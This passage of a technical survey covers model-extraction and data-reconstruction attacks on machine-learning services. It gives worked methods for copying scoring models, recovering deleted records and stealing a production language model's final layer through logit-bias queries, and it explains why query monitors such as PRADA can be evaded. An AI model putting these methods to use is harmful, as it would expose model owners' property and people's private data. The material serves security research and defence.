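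Suppose the known records of the example model contribute a total of -0.311 for x1, -0.622 for x2 and -0.622 for the intercept. The missing record must then contribute 0.311, 0.622 and 0.622. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives the record, (0.5, 1). The model's probability for this record is 0.622, so p - y equals 0.622 only if y is 0, meaning the person's true label was "no".

Balle and colleagues note that the attack works whether or not the model overfits. If training included a penalty, the attacker also needs to know its strength, λ. They call this attacker powerful but unrealistic and use the scenario mainly to test defences, since a defence that stops this attacker will also stop weaker ones.

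### Models that store training records

Kernel logistic regression is a nonlinear relative of logistic regression that keeps some of its training records as parameters. The score of class i is

zi = αi1 K(x, x1) + αi2 K(x, x2) + ... + bi

Here x1, x2 and so on are complete training records, not single features. The kernel K measures how similar the input is to each of them. Anyone who recovers all the parameters also gets the stored records.

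Tramèr and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with 64 pixels each. Their first model stored 20 training images, and they assumed that the attacker knew this number. They made 5,000 queries, each of which gave ten equations, and extracted the model by solving these 50,000 equations for 1,490 unknowns. The pixels of the stored images made up 1,280 of these unknowns. The recovered images they show clearly resemble real training images.

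Their second model stored all 1,257 training images, but the attacker's copy could store only ten. With 10,000 equations in 750 unknowns, the recovered images resembled the average training image of each digit instead of individual images. The evidence in both tests is visual, since the researchers don't report how many recovered images an attacker could match to a training image. They note that none of the prediction services offered kernel logistic regression at the time.

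### Reconstructing faces from a copied model

A model can reveal what a class looks like even if it doesn't store any records. In model inversion, the attacker searches for the input that gives a chosen class the highest probability. If each class in a face recognition model is one person, this search can produce a recognisable image of that person's face.

Tramèr and colleagues extracted the 40-person face model described earlier with 41,216 queries, then ran the inversion on their copy, which required no further queries. Inverting the original model directly takes about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40. The faces recovered from the copy looked the same as those recovered from the original. By their estimate, the direct attack would take 16 hours, while theirs took ten hours of computation and under an hour of queries.

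For a single face, the direct attack needed only half as many queries as copying the model first. But with log-ratios, copying the model would need only 10,305 exact answers, fewer than the direct attack needed for one face.

This doesn't carry over to credit scoring. Iurada and colleagues note that inversion generally recovers a typical member of a class, not a specific training record. The class "defaults on loans" contains thousands of people, so a typical member doesn't identify any one of them. Inverting a binary linear model produces an extreme input rather than a typical one. If both features of the example model range from -1 to 1, the input with the highest probability of "yes" is (1, -1), a corner of the permitted range, whatever the training data looked like.

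### Reconstructing a deleted record

People can ask a company to delete their data, and the company may then retrain its model without that data. An attacker who has the parameters from before and after the retraining can use the difference to reconstruct the deleted record, even though neither set reveals much by itself.

Let θ+ be the parameters of a ridge regression before the deletion and θ- the parameters after it. The deleted record is x, with a 1 added for the intercept, and its outcome is y. Subtracting the two models' zero-gradient equations gives

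C(θ+ - θ-) = (y - x·θ-)x, where C = X^T X + λI

X contains all the records from before the deletion, and I is the identity matrix. The factor in brackets is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted record. The left side is therefore a multiple of x. The last entry of x is 1, so dividing the left side by its own last entry gives x.

Suppose a linear regression with one feature and no penalty is trained on three records with x = 0, 1 and 2 and outcomes 1, 3 and 2. The fitted line is 0.5x + 1.5. After the owner deletes the third record, the line becomes 2x + 1, so θ+ - θ- = (-1.5, 0.5). Multiplying by C, which has rows (5, 3) and (3, 3), gives (-6, -3). Dividing by the last entry, -3, gives (2, 1), so the deleted record had x = 2. The last entry is also the new line's error on that record. The new line predicts 5 at x = 2, so the deleted outcome was 5 - 3 = 2.

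The attacker usually doesn't know C, but Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public data with the same distribution. C's overall size cancels in the division, so only the proportions of the estimate have to be right. If the public sample in the example had a mean of 1.1 instead of 1 and a mean square of 1.8 instead of 1.67, the attacker would get x = 1.87.

The attack also assumes that the owner deleted exactly one record and fully retrained the model. If the owner deletes several records at once, the left side becomes a weighted sum of those records, and dividing by its last entry gives a mixture that may resemble none of them.

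Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on 2018 census income data from New York, California and Texas. For ridge regression, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, although the attacker ignored λ and estimated C. The models explained only about 30% of the variation in income, which shows again that the attack doesn't depend on overfitting. A poor fit helps the attacker, because deleting a record that the new model predicts perfectly doesn't change the parameters and so reveals nothing about the record.

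For logistic regression, each record's contribution to C has to be multiplied by p(1 - p), and the equation is only approximate. The reconstructions were less accurate, but many were still very similar to the deleted records, and the attack beat simple guesses based on the public data.

Bertran and colleagues gave the attacker the parameters directly. If the service returned exact answers, an attacker could recover them with d + 1 queries before the deletion and d + 1 after it. Rounding is a bigger obstacle here than in ordinary extraction. In a model trained on 30,000 records, one record typically shifts the weights by on the order of 1/30,000, so the attacker needs line searches precise enough to measure this change. An attacker who first queries the service after the deletion also needs the old version to still be available. *TRACE* (2026), which reconstructs deleted text from language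 models, notes that providers often keep old versions for rollback or auditing.

*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) describes attacks that only compare a model's answers before and after a deletion, including one that estimates the outcome of a known deleted record. *DRAUN* (2025) extends reconstruction to federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data.

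Deletions can also expose people who stay in the data set. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a published median. If there is an odd number of values and someone above the median deletes their record, the median can move to the next lower value, which belongs to someone else. The researchers also construct a task in which an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire data set by deleting those records one by one. They designed this task for the proof, and it isn't a linear regression, so it doesn't show that retraining a scoring model would expose the remaining customers in the same way.

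## Why linear models are easier to copy than trees and neural networks

Linear and logistic models have five properties that make them cheap to extract. Most other models lack at least one of them:

| Property | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Few parameters | The attacker needs more answers to determine them all |
| A known formula | The attacker has to fit a generic model, which takes more queries and gives a less exact copy |
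| An invertible output function | Different scores produce the same answer, so an answer may not give an equation |
| One rule for all inputs | An answer reveals only the part of the model that applies to that input |
| Almost no equivalent parameter sets | A numerical search can get stuck, and exact recovery may be impossible |

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which are not invertible. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum like a linear model, then returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With the example model's parameters, a ReLU unit returns 0.5 at (0, 0), which gives the attacker the usual equation. At (-1, 0) and (-2, 0), the scores are -1.5 and -3.5, but the unit returns 0 for both, so the attacker learns only that neither score is positive.

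Neural networks also have many equivalent parameter sets, while logistic regression with exact probabilities has only one solution. Reordering the units of a 20-unit layer, along with their connections, never changes the output, and there are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. Any of them would suit the attacker, but the average of two equivalent networks is usually a different and worse network, so a search that starts between them can end at a poor copy.

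More training data doesn't make a linear model harder to extract, but other models can grow with the data. Kernel models store training records, and a decision tree can add branches, although its size also depends on the problem. For example, Tramèr and colleagues attacked a tree with 193 leaves that was trained on 430 survey records, and one with 26 leaves that was trained on 1,000 loan records.

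### Decision trees

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is at least $30,000, until the input reaches an end point called a leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same prediction. If the tree tests age only when income is at least $30,000, queries with lower incomes can't reveal the age test. The attacker has to reach every leaf at least once, because a leaf's prediction can't be worked out from the predictions of other leaves.

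Tramèr and colleagues used the label and confidence score together to identify each leaf. Starting from one input, their attack varies each feature in turn, using line searches for numeric ones. When the output changes, the attacker has found one of the tree's splits and a new leaf, and repeats the process from there. The attack is faster if the service accepts incomplete records. BigML stopped at the first split that needed a missing field and named the field, so an attacker could start with an empty record and work down from the top of the tree.

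They tested both versions of the attack on eight trees that BigML users had made public. With incomplete records, the attack took between 1,150 and 29,609 queries, or roughly 17 to 100 per leaf, and every copy agreed with its target on more than 99.6% of inputs. With complete records only, copying the largest tree took 101,057 queries.

The attack on decision trees depends on different leaves giving different answers. The survey tree's 193 leaves had only 28 distinct combinations of label and confidence, and the attack with complete records missed many leaves, reaching 92% agreement on test data. Rounding the confidence values also hurts this attack more than it hurts extraction of a linear model, because it makes more leaves look alike. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on four of the six classification trees, while rounding to four decimals had no effect on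 the extraction of softmax models. The researchers didn't try to extract trees from labels alone. They suspected that ensembles, which combine many models, would be harder to copy, but didn't test this.

### Curved boundaries and small networks

Like kernel logistic regression, a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel compares inputs with stored training records, which allows a curved boundary. Adding features, the method that works for quadratic models, would require infinitely many features here. An RBF support vector machine also returns no probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues therefore retrained copies on labels. The copies reached over 99% agreement with the original after about 2,050 queries on average, compared with 827 for linear models. A curved boundary alone gave the owner little protection against an approximate copy.

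They also attacked a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units, which predicts race from the Adult data. The softmax model for the same task has 530 parameters and took 530 queries to copy. The network has 2,225 parameters:

| Queries | Agreement on test data | Agreement on uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

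Each answer contains four independent probabilities, so even 1,112 queries give twice as many equations as unknowns. The remaining errors probably come from the numerical search, which can stop at a local optimum. Still, an attacker who only needs the right label for typical customers could stop at 1,112 queries. The network's complexity makes it much harder to copy exactly, but has less effect on a rough copy.

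### Deeper networks from labels alone

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered the parameters of deeper trained networks from labels alone. The networks have four or six hidden layers of 16 ReLU units each and classify 784-pixel images into ten classes.

The attack uses the linear pieces of the network. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive output, the network is linear and its decision boundary is flat. The boundary bends where a unit switches. The attacker finds thousands of these bends and uses line searches, much as in the Lowd-Meek algorithm, to measure the boundary's slope on both sides of each one. Together, the bends caused by one unit reveal its weights, except for their overall sign, which determines the side on which the unit is active.

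Earlier work found each unit's sign by starting at 100 to 1,000 bends per unit and following the boundary away from each bend. The researchers who developed this step had tested it on trained networks only with access to the networks' internals. Ito and colleagues instead compare the angles between the slopes and the recovered weights, which requires no further queries. With 50 bends per unit, their main method found the right sign for 506 of 510 units in a wider network, but in that test they gave it error-free values for the other parameters it needed.

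| Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% and 100% |
| 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.9% and 99.7% |

The two agreement figures are for networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. The researchers measured agreement on random inputs rather than images. They recovered every unit except those that are never or almost never active.

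At Amazon's 2016 price, the smaller attack would cost about $530,000 and the larger one over $10 million. A linear classifier for the same images has 7,850 parameters. Copying it would take 785,000 queries and cost $78.50, assuming the 100 labels per parameter that Tramèr and colleagues used for softmax models.

The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture and can send any real numbers as inputs, and that the service computes with high precision. Most of these assumptions fail for large language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that these models take words or word fragments instead of arbitrary numbers, contain components that attacks on ReLU networks cannot handle, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted in this way.

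### Attention layers

One of those components is attention, which combines the items in a sequence by giving each a weight that depends on the others. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah et al., 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a simple attention model with the algebra used for logistic regression. The model takes a sequence of d-dimensional vectors and returns one number. Its parameters are a vector v, which gives each item a value, and a d × d matrix W, which determines the attention weights.

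A sequence of one item gets all the attention, so its output depends only on v. With two items, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, which the attacker can invert. Take d = 1, v = 2 and W = 0.5:

1. The sequence (1) returns 2, which is v.
2. The sequence (2, 1) returns 3.245. The two items have values of 4 and 2, so the first must have an attention weight of 0.6225.
3. The logit of 0.6225 is 0.5, which is W.

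In general, the attack takes d queries to recover v and d^2 to recover W, one per parameter, as with logistic regression. If W has low rank r, meaning all its rows are combinations of r vectors, a number of queries proportional to rd is enough. Bhattamishra and colleagues also extend the method to slightly inaccurate answers and to yes-or-no answers, under additional assumptions.

The result covers a single attention unit, or "head", that the attacker can query with arbitrary vectors. Language models usually have several heads per layer and many layers. With several heads, different parameters can produce the same outputs for every input, so an attacker cannot identify the original parameters without further assumptions, even with unlimited queries.

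### The final layer of a language model

A typical language model ends in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the preceding text into a list of h numbers, the hidden state. The final layer multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix to get one score for each token (a word or word fragment), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. This is softmax regression, except that the attacker can't see the hidden state. In the attack on BERT classifiers described earlier, the attacker could compute the final layer's inputs.

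Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model's outputs still reveal information about its final layer, because the size of the hidden state, h, is much smaller than the number of tokens. Consider a model with three tokens, a hidden state of one number, and final-layer weights (2, -1, 0.5). Hidden states of 1 and 3 give the scores (2, -1, 0.5) and (6, -3, 1.5). Every possible list of scores is a multiple of (2, -1, 0.5), so the attacker learns that h is 1 and finds the weights up to a constant factor.

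For a real model, the attacker collects more than h score lists and finds h by counting how many are linearly independent. The attacker can also use the lists to recover the weight matrix up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h × h matrix, since the earlier layers could have compensated for any such multiplication.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities only for the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the score of any token. The attack used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with a fixed reference token. As in ordinary softmax extraction, differences between log-probabilities equal differences between scores, and the attacker can correct for the known bias.

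| OpenAI model | h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the sizes. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated that h for gpt-3.5-turbo was no more than about 4,650. They guessed that it was 4,096, because model sizes are often powers of two and faulty answers would inflate the count.

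After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Forbidding requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, one of the options the researchers had proposed, makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Even without log-probabilities, an attacker can find the scores by adjusting the biases until a different token comes out on top. The best version takes 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25. Removing the bias option would stop the known attacks, but customers use it to block unwanted words and control the output. By late 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025).

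That paper also examines how much more of the final layer an attacker could recover. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the final layer, so all hidden states lie on a sphere and all score lists lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. Finding the ellipse would remove about half the remaining uncertainty in the weights. But this takes about h^2/2 complete score lists, and the number of queries grows slightly faster than h^3. At September 2025 prices, Finlayson and colleagues estimate a cost of about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. For the largest model, their method would also take thousands of years to run. They tested the recovery only on small models and checked its accuracy on one with a million parameters.

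*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) also uses this linear structure, to compress a model's outputs without losing information as a step towards reconstructing hidden prompts. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to layers before the last, because those layers are not linear.

### Large and sparse linear models

A linear model can still be expensive to copy if it has enough features. With a million numeric features, extraction takes about a million exact scores, or $100 at Amazon's price. With labels only, it takes about 20 million queries and costs $2,000. Both amounts are far more than the 15 cents for the attack on Amazon, but far less than the $530,000 for copying a neural network with 13,546 parameters.

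If most of the million weights are zero, an attacker who sees exact scores needs fewer queries. Starting from the all-zero input, the attacker sets half of the features to 1. The score changes by the sum of their weights, so if it stays the same, those weights are almost certainly all zero. Otherwise, the attacker splits the group and tests again. If only 100 weights are non-zero, this takes at most about 2,000 queries, or 20 cents. A limit on how many features an input may contain, such as a maximum text length, would slow the search.

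The bigger obstacles are outside the model. An attacker needs more queries if one class is rare and the service returns only labels, and even a ten-feature scorecard is hard to copy if every query requires a loan application.

Binning also makes a linear model harder to copy, because the attacker has to find every bin edge, as with the splits in a tree. Tramèr and colleagues needed 1,485 queries to extract a binned logistic regression from Amazon, compared with 1,150 for a 26-leaf loan tree on BigML.

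## Protecting a proprietary scoring model

An owner who sells exact scores from a linear model lets any regular customer copy it. Suppose a broker buys the probabilities of 101 real applicants from a logistic model with 100 numeric features. If the applicants' records are linearly independent once a constant 1 is added to each for the intercept, the broker can calculate all the model's parameters from data it already has. The queries were all ordinary, and the broker can do the calculation on its own computer, out of the owner's sight.

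Rare categories delay the broker a little. If 1% of applicants are pilots, the broker needs 459 applicants for a 99% chance of including at least one pilot. Until one appears, the broker can't work out the weight for pilots, but the copy already works for everyone else.

### When copying is cheaper than paying

A customer who needs N predictions at a price of c each can pay Nc to the service. An attack with q queries costs qc plus other costs F, such as a programmer's time and the legal risk. Copying is cheaper when

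N > q + F/c

Tramèr and colleagues counted only the fees, so their break-even point for exact answers is d + 1 predictions. Other costs can move it a long way. The table assumes 100 features, $500 of other costs, and 50 queries per parameter if the service returns only labels:

| Price per prediction | Break-even with exact answers | Break-even with labels |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0005 | 1,000,101 | 1,005,050 |
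| $0.05 | 10,101 | 15,050 |
| $1 | 601 | 5,550 |

The first price was Google's minimum in 2016. At that price, the programmer costs far more than the queries, so withholding the scores raises the break-even point by only half a percent. At $1, withholding them raises it more than ninefold. Returning only labels therefore deters customers from copying the model mainly when predictions are expensive.

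Some attackers have a stronger incentive than the table shows. Someone who already has an extraction program has almost no other costs. A competitor who wants to sell predictions will compare the price of the copy with the cost of collecting data and training a model, rather than with the fees it would save.

Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, suggest that owners could price queries according to how much of the model a client has already learned. If a linear model returns exact answers, the first d + 1 independent queries reveal all of its parameters. For a model with 100 features, an owner who values a copy at $10,100 could charge $100 for each of the first 101 predictions and very little after that. The owner would in effect be selling the model, and few customers would pay $100 to try out a service.

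### Returning less and limiting queries

Zhao and colleagues describe the available defences as fragmented, which makes it hard for owners to choose. The simplest defence is to return less information. Rounding, noise and label-only answers all force attackers to send more queries, but none prevents them from making a good copy. *D-ADD* (2025) adds that distorting the scores without changing the most likely class offers almost no protection against attackers who ignore the scores and use only the labels.

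Returning less information makes most sense when customers don't need what is withheld. A label is enough for a shop that only wants to know whether to offer payment by instalments, but a lender that sets interest rates by the probability of default needs the probability itself.

The owner can also limit the number of queries per client. If each client may send L queries, an attack that needs q queries requires at least q/L clients, rounded up. For the example model, three clients with one query each could send (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), then combine their results to get the three equations needed to recover the model, which none of them could do alone. With 100 features and a limit of 20 queries a month, six clients can copy the model in one month, or one client can do it in six.

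Query limits work better if the service returns only labels. An attack that needs 5,050 queries would take one client 51 months at a limit of 100 a month, and by then the owner has probably retrained the model. An attacker could open 51 accounts instead, so the owner also has to make accounts hard to obtain, for instance by checking identities. The limit must still allow honest use. Someone checking their own credit score needs only a few queries a year, but a lender with 1,000 applicants a month can't use a service limited to 100 queries.

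Even a limit below d + 1 queries doesn't fully protect the model. A client who has sent only (0, 0) and (1, 0) knows b and w1, so they can predict the exact score wherever x2 is zero. As in the earlier example, a copy that ignores x2 still gets nearly all labels right if customers' x2 is always close to zero. The protection depends on how much real customers differ in the features the client hasn't varied.

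### Measuring what clients have learned

Kesarwani and colleagues estimate how much each client has learned from its queries, rather than counting them. Their first method trains a decision tree on the client's queries and the answers, then measures how much this tree reduces the uncertainty, or entropy, about the labels of a set of test records from the owner. The "extraction status" is this reduction as a percentage of the reduction achieved by the owner's own tree, and the method warns the owner when it passes a chosen threshold.

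Their second method records the range of feature values that a client has explored within each leaf of the owner's tree. These ranges form boxes, and the status is the share of each class's region that the boxes cover, weighted by how common the class is. It needs less storage than the first method but doesn't handle categorical features.

With either method, the monitor can look for collusion by pooling several clients' queries. Checking every possible group would take too long, so the monitor starts with the client who knows most and keeps adding whichever client contributes most to the group's knowledge. In one test, ten clients attacked a tree at the same time with 1,000 queries each. The status was 28% for the most knowledgeable client, 51% for a group of three and 69% for a group of five.

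Kesarwani and colleagues tested the monitor only on decision trees, and it could badly underestimate the risk to a linear model. Suppose a client sends the usual three queries to the example model and gets two answers above 0.5 and one below. A decision tree trained on the labels would answer "yes" whenever x2 is below 0.5. For inputs spread uniformly from -1 to 1, this tree reduces the entropy of the labels from 0.954 bits to 0.919, while the model reduces it to zero. The monitor would therefore report a status of about 4%, even though the client can already calculate all three parameters.

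Yan and colleagues also criticise this reliance on decision trees, and warn that alert thresholds are hard to set. Kesarwani and colleagues themselves point out that linear models can be stolen with about as many queries as they have features, and propose using other types of model in the monitor.

For a linear model with exact answers, the owner can measure a client's progress toward recovering the model by dividing the number of linearly independent queries by d + 1. This gives 33%, 67% and 100% after the three queries above, but it also reaches 100% for the broker with 101 real applicants. An accurate monitor can show that a client is able to copy the model, but almost every regular customer is able to, and the monitor can't show whether a client intends to. When the model returns only labels, the owner can use Otto and colleagues' test to find which answers a client can already predict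 with certainty.

### Looking for suspicious patterns

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) looks for signs of an attack in how a client's queries relate to one another. Many attacks on neural networks create artificial inputs by changing earlier ones in controlled steps. PRADA measures the distance from each new query to the closest earlier query in the same class. Among honest queries, these distances should roughly follow a normal distribution, so PRADA raises an alarm when they deviate too far from one.

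In tests on networks that recognise digits and traffic signs, PRADA caught most attacks within about 550 queries, and a slower one after more than 5,000. At suitable settings it raised no false alarms. But for traffic signs, it missed one attack unless the researchers chose a stricter threshold. That threshold caused many false alarms when an honest client sent successive pictures of the same sign. Juuti and colleagues conclude that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting. *D-ADD* considers PRADA unsuitable for detecting general copying attacks, because PRADA assumes that attackers mix inputs from clearly different sources.

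The timing is a bigger problem for linear models. PRADA starts testing only after about 100 queries, because it needs enough distances to judge their distribution. Tramèr and colleagues extracted six binary models, four of them with 11 queries or fewer. A client blocked after the hundredth query would already have enough answers to extract a model like those four.

False alarms also add up over time. At one setting, PRADA raised false alarms in 0.1% of blocks of 50 legitimate queries. A customer who sends 10,000 queries a month sends 200 such blocks. If false alarms were independent, that customer would have an 18% chance of triggering at least one in any given month. An owner with 1,000 customers of this size would have to investigate about 180 innocent customers a month.

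### The limits of inspecting queries

Better pattern detection cannot protect a linear model that returns exact answers. If a monitor lets honest customers send d + 1 independent records, an attacker can send the same kind of records. The monitor cannot tell the two clients apart from their logs, so it has to allow both or block both. This holds even if the monitor has unlimited computing power, and it requires no cryptographic assumptions.

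For other models, attackers may need carefully chosen queries, which a monitor can look for. But *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) proves that, for some models, a client can choose queries whose purpose no efficient observer can recognise, even one that sees every query and answer.

The proof relies on a problem called Learning Parity with Noise. A parity function has a secret set of positions in a string of bits and returns 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are the first and third, the string 110 gives 1 and 101 gives 0. Finding the secret positions is easy when every answer is correct, because each answer gives a linear equation in the secret. If some answers are randomly wrong, cryptographers know of no efficient way to find the positions from random strings.

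Canetti and Karchmer use such noisy equations to disguise the client's queries so that they look random to an observer. The client knows the secrets behind the disguise, so it can still extract useful information from the answers. An efficient observer learns nothing beyond what some random examples of the model's behaviour would reveal. The method works for decision trees of moderate size with yes-or-no features, if Learning Parity with Noise is hard even for algorithms that run in somewhat less than exponential time.

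Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) turns this into a general result about monitors. In the paper, a monitor is complete if honest clients can use the service freely, and sound if it catches clients who try to extract the model. Under the same assumption, no efficient monitor for moderately sized decision trees can be sound if it meets a basic form of completeness.

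The same paper explains how a monitor could provide provable security. If a model is hard to learn from random examples, a monitor can protect it by allowing only queries that resemble random examples. Linear models don't meet this condition, because an attacker can learn them from random inputs with exact scores, or from a larger number of random inputs with labels, without disguising any queries.

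These results cover only defences that inspect queries. An owner can still change the model's answers, limit how many it gives or choose who can use it, but each of these also affects customers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues similarly conclude that owners may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

### Why encrypted prediction doesn't help

Encrypted prediction solves a different problem. A hospital, for instance, may want a risk score for a patient without showing the patient's data to the company that owns the model. With homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, the example model would work as follows:

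1. The client encrypts the input (1, 0) and sends it.
2. The service multiplies the encrypted features by 2 and -1, adds them up and adds 0.5, without being able to read the input or the result.
3. The client decrypts the result and gets 2.5.

The client now has the equation w1 + b = 2.5, just as it would after an ordinary query. Reith and colleagues' attack on an encrypted system worked because encryption does not change the answer. The owner can return an encrypted label instead of a score, but this protects the model no more than an unencrypted label would.

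Encryption can even weaken the owner's defenses, because a service that can't read the inputs can't check whether they lie in the permitted range, look for suspicious patterns or count how many queries are independent, unless the protocol includes extra proofs. The owner can still count the total and charge for each query. Secure hardware has the same basic limit. It hides the stored parameters of a model running on a customer's device, but as Juuti and colleagues point out, the prediction interface remains open.

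### Proving that a model is a copy

An owner who can't prevent copying can try to prove it afterwards with a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the owner. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023), a review of such methods, finds that researchers have designed most of them for deep neural networks, partly because these networks have many more parameters in which to hide a mark.

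Some methods hide a string of bits in the parameters, which the owner can read only with access to the suspect model's parameters. Suppose the owner of the example model changes w1 from 2 to 2.0037 and treats the last two digits as a mark. An equation-solving attack copies these digits, but the thief can round the weight back to 2. For inputs with x1 between -1 and 1, rounding changes the probability by less than 0.1 percentage points.

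Other methods train the model to give wrong outputs for a few secret trigger inputs, which the owner can then try on a suspect model. A linear model can fit few such exceptions. If it predicts "yes" at (0, 0) and (1, 0), it must also predict "yes" at (0.5, 0), so the owner can't make that point a trigger without changing one of the other two labels. The owner could instead add a made-up job title with an unusual weight. A thief who queries every title would copy this weight, but one who uses real customers' records wouldn't. The review reports that even in neural networks, most watermarks of this type don't reliably survive model stealing.

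A fingerprint, by contrast, uses properties that the model already has. *Dataset Inference* (2021) tests whether a suspect model gives more confident answers on the owner's private training records than on similar public ones. The test almost never fails in the paper's theoretical example, a linear classifier trained on 50,000 records with 900 features of pure noise. Each training record affects the weights only slightly, so the difference is hard to detect from one record but clear when averaged over the whole data set.

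Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, show that the same test can accuse an innocent developer who trained a linear model on separate data from the same population. The probability of a false accusation is

1 - Φ(sqrt(kD)/(2·sqrt(2m)))

where m is the number of training records, D is the number of noise features, k is the number of private records that the owner reveals for the test, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 50,000 training records and ten noise features, revealing ten records gives a 49% chance of a false accusation. Revealing 10,000 gives 31%, and revealing all of them still gives 13%.

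More noise features would make the test more reliable, but they can also make the model much less accurate. In an example with a weak signal, Szyller and colleagues calculate that a linear model with 1,000 noise features classifies at most 62% of new records correctly, compared with up to 99.9% for a model with ten noise features. *Dataset Inference* avoids this conflict only if the data have both a strong signal and many noise features.

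For a scoring model, comparing the weights themselves may be better evidence. If the suspect service returns exact scores for the same features, the owner can extract the service's model with d + 1 queries. Two companies that train on different customers will get slightly different weights. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, and a thief rounds the stolen weights to two decimals, which keeps them within 0.005 of the originals. The chance that an independently trained model comes this close is about 20% for one weight and about one in 10^14 for all of 20 weights, if the differences are independent across weights.

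This comparison is much weaker if both companies trained on the same data, for example from a shared credit bureau. The thief can also weaken it by adding larger errors to the weights, which makes the stolen model somewhat less accurate. As with any ownership test, the owner also needs access to the suspect model.

### Trade secrets and contracts

A secret scoring formula can be a trade secret, but trade-secret law generally permits reverse engineering. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy, but expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery from that definition. A customer who honestly buys predictions and calculates the model's parameters from them therefore has a plausible defence. Opening accounts under false names would weaken it.

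The scale and method of the queries can matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court considered a bot that had collected more than 43 million life insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that collecting so many quotes could be improper even though each one was publicly available, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of misappropriation. The secret in that case was a database, and extracting a small linear model takes far fewer queries, so the ruling doesn't decide how a court would treat a customer who extracted a model from 101 ordinary answers.

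The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, allows people to acquire a secret by studying or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless a valid legal duty prevents it. It isn't obvious that a customer "possesses" a model that runs on someone else's server. The directive also allows other methods that conform to honest commercial practices, and both sides could argue over what that covers.

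A contract can create the duty that the directive mentions. The model's owner can forbid customers to reverse engineer the model, pool answers with others or use the answers to build a competing service. In the EU, a valid ban can stop a customer from relying on the reverse-engineering rule. In the US, a customer who ignores the ban may be liable for breach of contract, but it is less settled whether the breach also makes the extraction an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

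A contract binds only those who agree to it, but trade-secret law in both places can also apply to a third party who buys the formula knowing, or having reason to know, that the seller obtained it unlawfully. The owner still has to find the copy and prove where it came from.

A model that is this easy to extract may not qualify as a trade secret at all. US law protects information as a trade secret only if others can't readily ascertain it by proper means, and the EU directive has a similar requirement. A defendant could argue that a formula any customer can calculate from 101 answers was never secret. Both laws also require the owner to take reasonable steps to protect the secret. Query limits, contracts and rounded answers may therefore help an owner in court even if they wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

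If a model leaks and the culprit is known, the owner can still sue whoever took or knowingly used the secret. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the law cannot protect ownership of a leaked model. But once the formula is generally known, it stops being a trade secret, and people who learn it innocently from public sources can use it.

### Duties to explain decisions

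Lenders also have to explain some of their decisions, which limits how much they can keep secret. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

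The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. A complex formula on its own would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

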